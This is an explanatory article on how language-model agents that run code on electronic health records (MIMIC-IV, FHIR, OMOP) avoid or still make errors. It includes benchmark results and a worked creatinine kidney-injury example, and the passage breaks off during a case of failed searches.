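# Running code on health records to reduce hallucination in language model agents

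## What a health record contains and how a language model gets it wrong

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can answer questions about a patient's health record in ordinary language. A doctor might ask when a patient last had a kidney test, what the highest result was, or how many doses of an antibiotic the nurses gave. The answers read fluently whether or not they are right. A model can invent a test result, miscount the doses or get a subtraction wrong. Many developers therefore have the model write a short program, run it on the stored record, and let the model answer from the output. How much this helps depends on how hospitals store the record and which kind of mistake the model would otherwise make.

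An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's care. Nearly 96% of US hospitals had an EHR system in 2015 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). Part of the record is structured data, with laboratory results, prescriptions, diagnosis codes and admission times each stored in a named field. The rest is free text, such as the summary a doctor writes when a patient goes home or a radiologist's report on a scan. A program can extract a number exactly from a named field, but somebody has to interpret a phrase like "kidney function back to baseline", so running code helps mainly with the structured part.

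Because patient records are confidential, researchers mostly test models on two public collections of real records with no names. MIMIC-IV covers people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022. It includes 364,627 people, 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 ICU stays. The eICU database covers 200,859 unit stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015 (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*). It leaves out the free-text notes, while MIMIC-IV's notes are available as a companion dataset.

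*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) compares eight sets of test questions about structured records, including its own. Four use data from MIMIC or eICU, three use synthetic patients generated by a program, and one uses STARR, a Stanford research repository. Because four of the five sets based on real patients use MIMIC or eICU, results on real patients mostly reflect emergency and intensive care in the United States.

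Johnson and colleagues deliberately left MIMIC-IV uncleaned and warn that implausible values may remain, so an answer can match the record and still be wrong about the patient. To protect privacy, they also shifted each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200. The time between one patient's tests stays correct, but two patients admitted in "2130" may have come to the hospital years apart.

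### What one laboratory result consists of

In MIMIC-IV, a blood test result is one row in the labevents table. The table's documentation, MIMIC's *labevents*, lists columns that include a patient number, a test code, the value, the unit, the normal range and two times. The first time is usually when someone took the sample, so it is the one to use for a question about the state of the patient's blood at noon. The second, often much later, is when the result reached the laboratory system and staff could see it, which makes it the relevant time for a question about what the doctors knew at noon.

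The table stores each value as text and, if it is numeric, again as a number. In some rows the actual result is in a free-text comment, so a program that reads only the number column will miss it. Some rows also lack the number of the hospital stay they belong to. In version 2.1, patient numbers and dates matched 59,327,830 results to a stay, but only 98% of those rows included the stay number. A program that selects by stay number misses the other 1.2 million without showing an error message.

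Health records use codes in place of names. To find out which test a code in labevents refers to, a program has to look it up in a second table. For diagnoses, hospitals use the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). MIMIC-IV contains both the ninth and tenth versions, so one illness can appear under two unrelated codes. For example, controlled type 2 diabetes is 250.00 in the ninth version and E11.9 in the tenth. Trained staff assign the codes for billing after reading the signed notes, according to *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). Some entries have no ICD code, such as plain "diabetes mellitus" in eICU, because it is unclear which type the clinician meant.

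Tenner explains in *Wait--the creatinine is what?!?!?* (2013) that US laboratories use "conventional" units and most other countries use SI units. For creatinine, which is commonly measured in blood, UF Health's *creatinine blood test* gives the normal range for men as 0.7 to 1.3 mg/dL, or 61.9 to 114.9 µmol/L.

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys filter it out of the blood, so a rising level can be a sign that they are working less well. The level also depends on muscle mass, diet, age and activity (MedlinePlus, *What is a creatinine test?*). The rows below show creatinine results for an invented patient.

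| Time (invented patient) | Place | Creatinine | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five months before admission | Clinic | 1.3 | mg/dL |
| Day 1, 08:00 | Hospital | 0.9 | mg/dL |
| Day 2, 08:00 | Hospital | 1.0 | mg/dL |
| Day 3, 07:00 | Hospital | 1.1 | mg/dL |
| Day 3, 20:00 | Hospital | 124 | µmol/L |

### Tables, FHIR and OMOP

MIMIC-IV and eICU are relational databases: sets of tables in which shared identifiers, such as a patient number, connect the rows of one table to those of another. Programmers retrieve data from them with SQL (Structured Query Language). A query for one patient's results on one test, in order of time, looks like this, with placeholders for both numbers:

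```
SELECT charttime, valuenum, valueuom
FROM labevents
WHERE subject_id = 1001 AND itemid = 777
ORDER BY charttime;
```

The first line of the query names the columns to return, the second names the table, and the third specifies the patient and the test. To write the query, a model needs the database's schema, which describes the tables and fields and how they link, and the right code for creatinine. Schemas vary between hospitals, so a query written for one hospital's database will generally fail on another's.

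FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard for exchanging health records between computer systems. It is published by the standards organisation HL7 and divides a record into small units called resources, each of a fixed type. A hospital visit is an Encounter, a test result is an Observation, and a prescription is a MedicationRequest. References link these resources to one another and to the Patient. Lee and colleagues contrast this nested, linked structure with the flat tables of a relational database. A program often has to follow several links to collect the data needed to answer one question. FHIR records can also take up a lot of space. In *MIMIC-IV on FHIR*, Bennett, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) converted MIMIC-IV into some 584 million resources, with a median of 452 laboratory results and 2,935 charted bedside observations per patient. For a sample of 100 patients,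 the FHIR files took up 7.5 times as much space as the original tables.

OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) is a common layout into which hospitals convert their data so that researchers can run the same analysis at many sites. It is also a relational database, as the All of Us Research Program's *Understanding OMOP Basics* explains, so SQL works on it. But every OMOP site uses the same tables and a shared set of codes, called "concepts". *OHDSI Standardized Vocabularies*, a paper from the research network that maintains OMOP, reports over 10 million concepts from 136 vocabularies. Each creatinine value becomes one row in the measurement table, according to Emory OMOP's field guide.

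HL7's *Definitions for the Measurement logical model* notes that OMOP, though a standard, recommends no particular unit for individual measurements. A valid OMOP database can therefore hold 1.1 and 124 in the same column, with only a second column to show that they are in different units.

| | MIMIC-IV | FHIR | OMOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result is | a row in labevents | an Observation | a row in measurement |
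| Patient | subject_id | subject (a reference) | person_id |
| Test | itemid | code | measurement_concept_id |
| Number | valuenum | valueQuantity: value | value_as_number |
| Unit | valueuom | valueQuantity: unit | unit_concept_id |
| Time of test | charttime | effectiveDateTime | measurement_datetime |

### How a model produces a number, and where code comes in

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short stretch of text such as a common word, part of a longer one, or a few digits. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, usually among the more likely, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The model might write a creatinine of 1.1 as "1", then a point, then another "1". If the result is in the text the model has received, the most likely digits are usually the right ones,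 and current models also get short sums right. But the model uses the same process to copy a value, calculate a difference or fill a gap with something typical, and the finished sentence looks the same in each case.

A patient's whole record is often too long to give to a language model. Lee and colleagues found that an average patient's record in FHIR format was about 3 million tokens, far more than the models they tested could process at once.

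Developers work around this by turning the model into an agent, which works in steps, calling tools and reading their output before it answers. Suppose a user asks for a patient's highest creatinine during a hospital stay. The model first writes a plan, such as finding the code for creatinine, then turns it into an action, such as an SQL query. The database returns rows, which the software adds to the model's input. The model then either plans the next step or answers.

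Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe this loop mathematically. At step t the agent has a goal g and a "belief state" b_t, its working picture of the situation. The plan p_t depends on b_t and g, and the action a_t depends on b_t and p_t. The result of the action then goes into the next belief state, b_(t+1). The agent only ever gets partial views of the true state of its surroundings. With a health record, it sees only the rows that its queries fetched. Because every plan and action depends on the belief state, an early mistake, such as misreading a code as creatinine, can carry through to the answer.

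A code interpreter is a tool that an agent can call. The model writes a program, usually in Python, and the interpreter runs it on the data and returns the output, so the program does the adding and counting. The best-scoring agent that Lee and colleagues tested had a code interpreter.

Engineers call this kind of computation deterministic, meaning that the same program run on the same data gives the same output. The program must contain no random step and must not depend on the clock, since a query for "the last 24 hours" can return a different answer tomorrow even if nobody has edited it. The data must also stay the same. The codes for some laboratory tests changed by accident between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of MIMIC-IV, and until Johnson and colleagues corrected this in version 3.1, an unchanged query could return the wrong test or nothing.

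The guarantee also applies only once the program has been written. The model that writes it usually picks its tokens partly by chance, so the same question may produce a different program next time, with another table or time window, and a different answer. Because agents' errors vary between runs, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built *MIRAGE-Bench* around frozen snapshots. They stop an agent just before a point where it is likely to go wrong and examine only its next action. A deterministic program can also be wrong, in which case it repeats the same error every time it runs on the same data.

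### Four kinds of error

A hallucination about a health record is a statement that a model presents as fact but the record does not support. It can arise in four ways.

A fabricated value has no source in the record. The model might report a creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL for the example patient on the evening of day 2, when the laboratory ran no test. In a miscalculation, the model uses real values but gets the arithmetic wrong, as when it is given forty correct blood sugar readings and reports the wrong average.

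A silent error occurs when a program runs without an error message but returns a plausible answer to the wrong question. Such errors are easy to make with MIMIC-IV's drug records. Johnson and colleagues explain that if a nurse gives 200 mg of a drug as two 100 mg doses, the detailed administration table gains three rows: one for the whole administration and one for each dose scanned. A program that counts rows to find out how often the patient received the drug will count them correctly but report three administrations instead of one.

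The remaining kind of error is a clinical inference that the data do not support, which can occur even when every number in the answer is right. For example, a model may correctly report a high creatinine level and then add that the patient has kidney disease. According to MedlinePlus, dehydration, intense exercise and a diet high in meat can also raise creatinine, and a single high result cannot diagnose a specific condition.

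Researchers disagree about which of these errors are hallucinations. Lin and colleagues define the term broadly. In an agent, they count "fictitious or erroneous operations", including plans that look plausible but are logically flawed, so the faulty dose count is a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues call a wrong action hallucinated only if the model made up or misperceived something in the material before it. They treat errors from poor logic or missing domain knowledge as ordinary mistakes, which would usually include a miscalculation. By their definition, the dose count would be a hallucination if the model had misread a description of the table, and an ordinary mistake if it had never received one. An unsupported diagnosis could be either, depending on whether the model invented a finding or reasoned badly from real ones.

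Two studies could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same agent making the same errors. Knowing where each error entered is more useful for deciding what to fix. Running code can replace recalled values with fetched ones and the model's own arithmetic with the computer's, provided the model then reports the output faithfully. It doesn't by itself prevent silent errors, which are in the code, or unsupported diagnoses, which the model can add after the code has run.

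## Choosing what to compute and what to leave to the model

Counting, filtering, adding and measuring the time between events are the parts of a health-record question that benefit most from code. Each has an exact answer and requires repeating a simple operation on many rows. For example, finding how many of a patient's creatinine results were above 1.2 mg/dL requires comparing every result with 1.2 and keeping a count. A program does this the same way for every row, while a language model working without code can pick out the wrong value among similar-looking rows, skip a row or lose count.

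Dates can also cause errors. MIMIC-IV's shifted dates begin in 2100, so a hospital stay can run through the end of February 2100. From 20:00 on 28 February to 08:00 on 2 March of that year is 36 hours, because 2100 is not a leap year. A model that assumes every fourth year is a leap year adds a day and gets 60. Python's date library applies the full leap-year rule, so a program that uses it returns 36 even if nobody thought about leap years.

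Reading a single value is much easier for a model than counting. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 1,624 questions about the vital signs of 200 MIMIC-IV patients, each with 1 to 50 sets of measurements. Most models scored above 85% when asked for a patient's heart rate or temperature at a stated time. Scores were much lower when a model had to find the time of the highest reading or count the readings that met a condition, and some models fell below 15%. Many of the 17 were small, so the gap between the operations is more informative than the scores. Extra training on medical text did not help, and it sometimes lowered a model's numerical accuracy by more than 30%.

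### How small errors add up

Suppose a model handles each row of a table correctly 98% of the time, and a mistake on one row makes a mistake on the next no more likely. The chance that it gets all 25 rows of a short table right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 25 times, which is about 60%. In general, a model with accuracy p per step completes n steps without a mistake with probability p^n. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to find the number of steps H at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

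```
H = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

The last column below shows the formula's results when s is one half. The column for 452 rows matches the median number of laboratory results per patient that Bennett and colleagues counted in MIMIC-IV.

| Accuracy per row | All 25 rows right | All 452 rows right | Rows at which half of attempts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 0.01% | about 34 |
| 99% | 78% | 1% | about 69 |
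| 99.9% | 98% | 64% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 96% | about 6,900 |

A model that looks nearly perfect on short tables can therefore be unreliable on a full record. The table also shows that cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the usable length by ten.

Both formulas assume that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from -99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts.

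The researchers then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors they planted, the more often the model got later turns wrong. For models like these, p^n overestimates the chance of a correct answer, because one mistake makes the next more likely. For a simple count, it can also underestimate that chance, because missing one row and counting another twice still gives the right total.

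### Execution is one stage of five

Besides getting the arithmetic right, a model answering a question about a record has to understand what the user is asking, find the right data, choose the right sequence of steps and report the result accurately. The chance of a correct answer is the product of the probabilities that each of these five stages succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. The values below are illustrative.

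| Stage | What has to go right | With code | Without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | The model takes the question as the user meant it | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Retrieval | It finds the right table, codes and rows | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Program | It chooses steps that answer the question | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Execution | The steps are carried out correctly | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Report | The answer matches the result | 0.97 | 0.97 |
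| **Product** | | **0.75** | **0.45** |

The 0.60 is the chance of handling all 25 rows correctly when the chance for each row is 98%. The program stage has the same value in both columns because a model without code still needs a correct method, even if it only works through that method in text.

Running code raises the share of correct answers from 45% to 75% by improving a single factor, execution. It can't raise the share any further, because execution is then at 1.00. Raising interpretation and retrieval from 0.90 to 0.95 each would bring the share to about 83%.

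Code also changes which errors remain. About 25 of every 100 questions answered with code get a wrong answer, and in about 23 of those 25, the mistake came before the code ran. Many of these errors are silent, meaning the code runs successfully but the answer is wrong. Every query in *EHR-Complex* (2026), a set of test questions about health records, had already run successfully, but people still compared a sample of the queries with the questions to catch silent errors.

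### A kidney-injury rule as a program

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors commonly diagnose it with a rule from KDIGO (Kidney Disease: Improving Global Outcomes), a foundation that writes international guidelines. Under the 2012 version, a patient meets the definition in any of three ways:

- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours;
- creatinine rises to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within seven days;
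- the patient passes less than 0.5 mL of urine per kilogram of body weight per hour for at least six hours.

The 2012 KDIGO criteria for acute kidney injury are about to change. *Predictive model for acute kidney injury in critical patients with pulmonary embolism* still treats them as the official guideline, but KDIGO's *acute kidney injury* page reports that a 2026 draft has been through public review. In its feedback form for the draft, KDIGO (2026) proposes to define the condition by abnormalities of kidney "function or structure" that arise within seven days, "in the appropriate clinical context". A program can test for a creatinine rise of 0.3 mg/dL, but somebody has to judge whether the clinical context is appropriate. Any program that applies the criteria should state which version it uses.

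Even the 48-hour criterion does not specify which earlier result to compare with. *Prediction of acute kidney injury in patients with acute pesticide poisoning* uses the lowest value in the preceding 48 hours. The program below applies this rule to the invented patient's four hospital results, with made-up dates.

```
from datetime import datetime, timedelta

rows = [
    (datetime(2130, 3, 1, 8),  0.9, "mg/dL"),
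    (datetime(2130, 3, 2, 8),  1.0, "mg/dL"),
    (datetime(2130, 3, 3, 7),  1.1, "mg/dL"),
    (datetime(2130, 3, 3, 20), 124, "umol/L"),
]
divide_by = {"mg/dL": 1, "umol/L": 88.4}
results = [(t, value / divide_by[unit]) for t, value, unit in rows]

for t, value in results:
    start = t - timedelta(hours=48)
    window = [r for r in results if start <= r[0] <= t]
    t_low, low = min(window, key=lambda r: r[1])
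    if value - low >= 0.3:
        hours = (t - t_low).total_seconds() / 3600
        print(f"{t}: {value:.2f} mg/dL, up {value - low:.2f} in {hours:.0f} h")
```

It prints one line:

```
2130-03-03 20:00:00: 1.40 mg/dL, up 0.40 in 36 h
```

The program first converts all the results to the same unit. One mg/dL of creatinine equals 88.4 µmol/L, so 124 µmol/L is 1.40 mg/dL. For the last result, the 48-hour window starts at 20:00 on day 1, which excludes the 0.9 mg/dL result from that morning. The lowest remaining value is 1.0 mg/dL, from 08:00 on day 2. The rise is therefore 0.40 mg/dL over 36 hours, and the patient meets the criterion.

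Small changes to the program would introduce silent errors. If it kept only the rows in mg/dL, the largest rise would be 0.2 mg/dL over 47 hours, and it would miss the kidney injury. If it ignored the units, it would subtract 1.0 from 124 and reach the right conclusion from a meaningless difference. As written, the program stops with an error if a unit is missing from its list.

Rounding can also change the result. If the laboratory had not run the test on day 2, the lowest value in the window would be 1.1 and the rise would be 0.303, just enough to meet the criterion. But if the program rounded the last result to 1.4 before subtracting, Python would compute 1.4 - 1.1 as 0.2999999999999998, because it stores decimals in binary. The patient would then not meet the criterion, even though the computer had executed the program correctly.

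The program does not test the 1.5-times criterion, which depends on which earlier value counts as the patient's baseline. It also does not determine why the creatinine rose.

### Tests on hospital tables

*Large language models are poor clinical administrators* (Klang, Sorin and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit of code on real hospital data. The study drew small tables, with 5 to 25 rows and 5 to 25 columns, from 50,000 emergency visits in 2024 at Mount Sinai's seven New York hospitals. Nine models had to count the rows that met one condition (the counting task) or several conditions at once, including at least one exclusion (the filtering task).

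For both tasks, the researchers put the table in the prompt and asked for the answer directly. They also asked some of the models to write out their reasoning first. For filtering only, they had every model write a Python program, which they ran on the table. The study comprised 32,950 queries in all. The results for filtering include these:

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Code | Badly formatted replies with code |
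|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 77.4% | nearly all correct | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 35.2% | 73.1% | nearly all correct | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 21.9% | 35.8% | nearly all correct | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 85.8% | no usable score | 98% |

The smallest model in the table, Qwen-2.5-7B, gained the most. On its own, it answered about one in five filtering questions correctly. It could express the filtering conditions in a working program but could not reliably apply them to 25 rows itself.

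Adding rows reduced accuracy far more than adding columns did, as expected if errors build up row by row. GPT-4o's accuracy with written reasoning fell from about 95% on the smallest tables to below 60% on larger ones. If errors were independent across rows, 95% accuracy on five rows would imply about 77% on 25 rows, so the actual decline was steeper than independent errors would produce.

The evidence for code is limited because only 450 of the 32,950 queries used it, 50 for each model. If a model got all 50 right, its true accuracy could still be as low as about 93%. Klang and colleagues also left out every visit with missing data, a common reason for a program to return a wrong count. The models are also old by now, and the GPT-4o version dates from August 2024.

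The models also had trouble with formatting. The researchers required each reply in JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs, and Llama-3.3-70B failed to produce it in 98% of its code trials. Three versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, each a different size, failed in 34% to 50% of theirs. These failures are at least visible, because the software gets no answer. The models had only one attempt and saw no error messages, whereas an agent could read the error and try again.

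In *EHRStruct*, Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025) covered a wider range of questions, including some that call for medical judgement. They wrote 2,200 questions for 11 tasks, half about synthetic patients and half about real ones from eICU, and tested 20 models without code. They also built EHRMaster, a method in which the model writes a plan in plain language, matches the plan's terms to the table's column names, and then decides whether to write a program or reason directly.

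The direct scores in the table below are for synthetic patients. The figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last two rows, which show AUC (guessing scores 50 and a perfect predictor scores 100).

| Task | Gemini 1.5, direct | Gemini 1.5, EHRMaster | Gemini 2.5, direct | Gemini 2.5, EHRMaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter ("less than") | 34 | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| Count | 32 | 96 | 92 | 97 |
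| Average | 41 | 96 | 82 | 95 |
| Sum | 21 | 94 | 83 | 97 |
| Subtract two fields | 19 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Add two fields | 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Predict death (AUC) | 55.6 | 62.3 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Predict a disease (AUC) | no valid output | 54.0 | 54.1 | 55.1 |

With EHRMaster, the older model did as well as the newer one on the tasks that depend only on the data. Across the three Gemini models that Yang and colleagues tested, EHRMaster scored between 80 and 100 on every such task, but between 54 and 65 on predicting death or disease.

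The gains did not come from code alone. The direct prompts told the models not to explain their answers, so the models couldn't work through a calculation in writing, and EHRMaster added planning and column matching as well as code. With Gemini 2.0, EHRMaster scored 80 and 87 on the two arithmetic tasks, below the 90 and 94 of the best earlier methods. Code subtracts reliably, so the errors must have come from another stage, such as choosing the wrong column or reasoning directly when a program was needed.

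The low prediction scores have a different cause. In one sample question, the table lists a synthetic patient's temperature, pain score, weight, smoking, housing and mood on a single day, and the model has to say whether the patient will die during the simulation. A program can average or sort those values, but the table doesn't state how they lead to death. It may not contain the information needed for the prediction, in which case neither code nor a better model would help much.

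### Whether stronger models still need code

It is unclear how long code will keep its advantage, since Gemini 2.5 answered every question on two arithmetic tasks correctly without it. But those tasks used small tables of synthetic patients. On real eICU patients, Gemini 2.5 got only 36% right when adding up one patient's temperature readings, a sum that has no clinical use but tests addition directly.

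Another low score on the eICU data probably comes from an ambiguous question rather than from arithmetic errors. GPT-4.1 got 96% right when asked how much a patient's weight had changed during a stay, but 11% when asked for the total amount the patient was charged. The sample table for the second question has separate columns for cost and tax. The question does not say whether to add them, and using a program to calculate the answer would not resolve that ambiguity.

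Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have become far better at repetitive work. In the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn without writing out its reasoning. R1, the version that writes out its reasoning, completed more than 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. With written reasoning, errors planted in the conversation no longer made later mistakes more likely. By this measure, GPT-5 could work through the 452 laboratory results of a typical MIMIC-IV patient, but not the 2,935 bedside observations. Rows of a health record are also longer and more confusing than the task's single words paired with small numbers.

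*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that uses data from watches and other wearable devices. It has 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 real people, with up to 500 days of heart rate, sleep, activity and similar measurements per person. Every question has ten options, so guessing would score 10%. About two thirds are data questions, which ask for something the measurements determine, such as a trend or the number of unusual days. The rest are health questions, which ask what the measurements mean. The main comparison tested 14 models without tools. The researchers then gave one of them, GPT-5.4, access to Python.

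| | All questions | Data questions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 without tools | 51.2% | 45.0% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with Python | 71.3% | 72.9% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools | 72.9% | 75.4% | 67.8% |

Python raised GPT-5.4's score by 28 points on data questions and by 5 on health questions. *EHRStruct* showed the same pattern with much older models. But Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools scored slightly higher on the data questions than GPT-5.4 with Python. A strong model can therefore match a weaker one that runs code, at least on 500 days of daily summaries. Lee, Chen and colleagues did not report a score for Gemini with Python.

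Neither model scored close to 100% on the data questions, even though a fixed program computed all the reference answers. If Python removes mistakes in execution, GPT-5.4's errors on the remaining 27% of questions must mostly come from other stages. Many of the questions depend on a definition, such as how many days count as a person's normal baseline or when a measurement has "recovered", and a program that uses a different definition will compute the wrong quantity even if its calculations are correct.

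*WearableQA* also shows how a model can guess where it should calculate. Some questions were about how closely two measurements moved together. GPT-5.4 without tools got 63% right for pairs whose link is obvious in advance, such as steps and calories burned, but only 15% for pairs whose link appears only in the person's data, such as resting heart rate and stress. The links were equally strong in both groups. The model seems to have relied on what is usually true of people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 94% on both groups, so not every model has this problem.

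Benchmark designers still have models use code for large tables. *SleuthBench* (2026) has models access tables of 1,000 rows through a Python tool, on the grounds that models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell. The studies it cites for this claim are from 2024, so the claim may be out of date. In its own tests, models with Python still had difficulty identifying which pattern in the data answered the question.

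Accuracy is therefore becoming a weaker reason to use code on short tables, though it is still a strong one on long records. Code is also easier to check, however good the model is. A reviewer can read a 20-line program, see that it uses a 48-hour window and run it again. To check a model's written count of 452 results, the reviewer would have to redo the count.

### A rule for dividing the work

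A step belongs in the program if it has only one right answer once the data and the definitions are settled. It belongs to the model if it involves deciding what the user means, choosing between definitions or interpreting free text. The model should then write each of its decisions into the program as a visible value, such as "48 hours" or "0.3 mg/dL", so that a clinician can check it. Applied to the question "Has this patient had an acute kidney injury, and why?", the rule gives this division:

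| Part of the question | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the 2012 definition and its 48-hour criterion | Model | The user did not specify one |
| Find the code for creatinine | Model and program | The model recognises the right name in a list that the program fetches |
| Convert units, select the window, find the lowest value, subtract, compare with 0.3 | Program | Each step has one right answer |
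| Look in the notes for dehydration or a new drug | Model | The evidence is in free text |
| Decide what caused the injury | Clinician, with the model's help | The numbers fit several causes |

Searching for a diagnosis code takes both a program and the model, because models are unreliable at recalling codes. If the model supplies the wrong code, the program can search the list correctly and still give the wrong answer. One *EHRStruct* task asked whether a list of diagnosis codes showed that a patient had a particular disease. EHRMaster instructed the model to supply the disease's code from memory if it could, and Gemini 2.5 scored 60, where guessing would score 50.

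A model can safely do some exact steps itself. If a query returns a single creatinine value with its unit and time, the model only has to copy it, and a second program would add little. Code is the better choice when the answer combines several rows or depends on a threshold, because a small mistake there can change "no" to "yes".

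## Finding the right data in the record

Before a program can count or subtract anything, the agent has to get the right data out of the record. Pasting the whole record into the prompt is rarely practical. The average record in Lee and colleagues' *FHIR-AgentBench* has about 9,000 resources and 3 million tokens. That is over 300 tokens per resource, because FHIR stores each value with fields for its code, unit, time and links.

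Four in five of the benchmark's questions depend on two or fewer resources in a patient's record, and the rest depend on about 70 on average. An agent can't tell from a question's wording how many it will need, since the same question may depend on one resource for one patient and hundreds for another.

### Two ways to retrieve

An agent can write its own query. On a FHIR server, a query is a line of text like the one below, which requests one patient's results for one test since 1 March 2130. The patient number and test code are placeholders.

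```
Observation?patient=1001&code=777&date=ge2130-03-01
```

A query like this returns few irrelevant results, but it works only if the agent knows the right code and field names. In *FHIRPath-QA* (2026), the model writes its query in FHIRPath, FHIR's query language, so a reviewer can see what the agent looked for.

The alternative is a ready-made tool that fetches all of a patient's resources of one type, such as every Observation. The agent only has to choose the type, but it may then have to find the relevant results among thousands.

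Researchers score retrieval by precision, the share of the fetched data that the question needs, and recall, the share of the needed data that the agent fetched. If F is the set of resources fetched and N the set needed, then F ∩ N is the set of resources in both, and the vertical bars mean "the number of":

```
precision = |F ∩ N| / |F|
recall    = |F ∩ N| / |N|
```

Suppose the invented patient from the earlier sections has 452 laboratory results, including the four creatinine results from the hospital stay. The program needs those four to find out whether creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours.

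| What the agent fetches | Fetched | Needed ones among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every laboratory result | 452 | 4 | 0.9% | 100% |
| Creatinine during the stay, in any unit | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Creatinine during the stay, in mg/dL only | 3 | 3 | 100% | 75% |

The last search has perfect precision, but it misses the result of 124 µmol/L and therefore the kidney injury. A narrower search usually raises precision but can lower recall. When a program filters the results, low recall is the more serious problem, because the program can discard 448 irrelevant results but cannot restore a missing one. Low precision matters more when the model has to read the results itself.

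### What FHIR-AgentBench found

*FHIR-AgentBench* has 2,931 questions, each about a single real patient from MIMIC-IV. The questions come from an earlier collection to which more than 200 healthcare professionals contributed. Lee and colleagues ran a reference SQL query for each question to get the correct answer and the resources it depends on. For about 24% of the questions, the correct answer is empty, for example because the patient never received the drug the question asks about. The researchers kept these questions so that agents could not assume there is always something to find.

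They tested single-step agents, which retrieve once and then answer, and multi-step agents, which can look at what came back and fetch more. OpenAI's o4-mini marked the answers, and it agreed with human markers on 97% of a sample of 500. These are the results for the agents that themselves ran on o4-mini:

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, writes its own query | 46% | 43% | 25% |
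| Single-step, fetches by type | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| Single-step, fetches by type, runs code | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Multi-step, fetches by type | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Multi-step, fetches by type, runs code | 35% | 68% | 50% |

The agent that wrote its own queries had the highest precision and the lowest recall. Adding code to the single-step agent raised correct answers from 22% to 33% without changing precision or recall, so the gain came from what the agent did with the data after fetching it. Adding code to the multi-step agent raised correct answers from 20% to 50%. Three other models scored between 44% and 47% as multi-step agents with code, and 20% or less without it.

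The size of the gain partly reflects the test conditions. Every model was limited to 32,000 tokens of input, or about 100 resources of average size. An agent that could run code could keep thousands of fetched resources in the program's memory and print only what it needed. A model with a longer input limit might therefore gain less from code.

The results also differed by the type of resource that the question depended on. A Procedure in FHIR is an operation or other treatment.

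| Needed resource | Single-step | Single-step with code | Multi-step | Multi-step with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounter | 88% | 55% | 89% | 79% |
| Procedure | 66% | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Observation | 2% | 20% | 1% | 37% |
| Medication or MedicationRequest | 5% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| None (empty answer) | 23% | 55% | 9% | 74% |

Code made the agents worse at questions about encounters, most of all in the single-step setting, where accuracy fell from 88% to 55%. Recall for these questions was above 98% with and without code, so nearly all the errors arose after retrieval. One likely reason is that a model can read a short list of visits and recognise which ones count, while a program needs an explicit rule. For example, one agent was asked how many times a patient had come to the hospital in the past year. Its program counted every Encounter and returned 2, but one was an outpatient visit,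 so the correct answer was 1. The agents also missed some answers because their programs crashed.

About half of the multi-step agent's 30-point gain came from questions whose correct answer is empty. These make up 24% of the benchmark, and code raised the score on them by 64 points, which adds about 15 points to the overall score. Some of these answers may have been right by luck, because an agent that searches in the wrong place also finds nothing.

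### Three searches that failed

One question was how many times a patient had ostomy output after a certain date. An ostomy is a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, and nurses record the output. The agent fetched all 98 of the patient's Procedure resources, a reasonable guess because creating an ostomy is a surgical procedure. Its program searched them for the name "Ostomy (output)", found no match and returned 0. The correct answer was 68. The hospital stores these measurements as Observations, which the agent never fetched.

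In the second case, the agent had to find when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 breaths a minute that day. It wrote a query using 9279-1, the code for respiratory rate in LOINC, an international standard for naming tests and measurements. The hospital uses its own code, 220210, so the server returned nothing. The agent reported that there was no such measurement, although the record had a rate of 21 at two in the morning.

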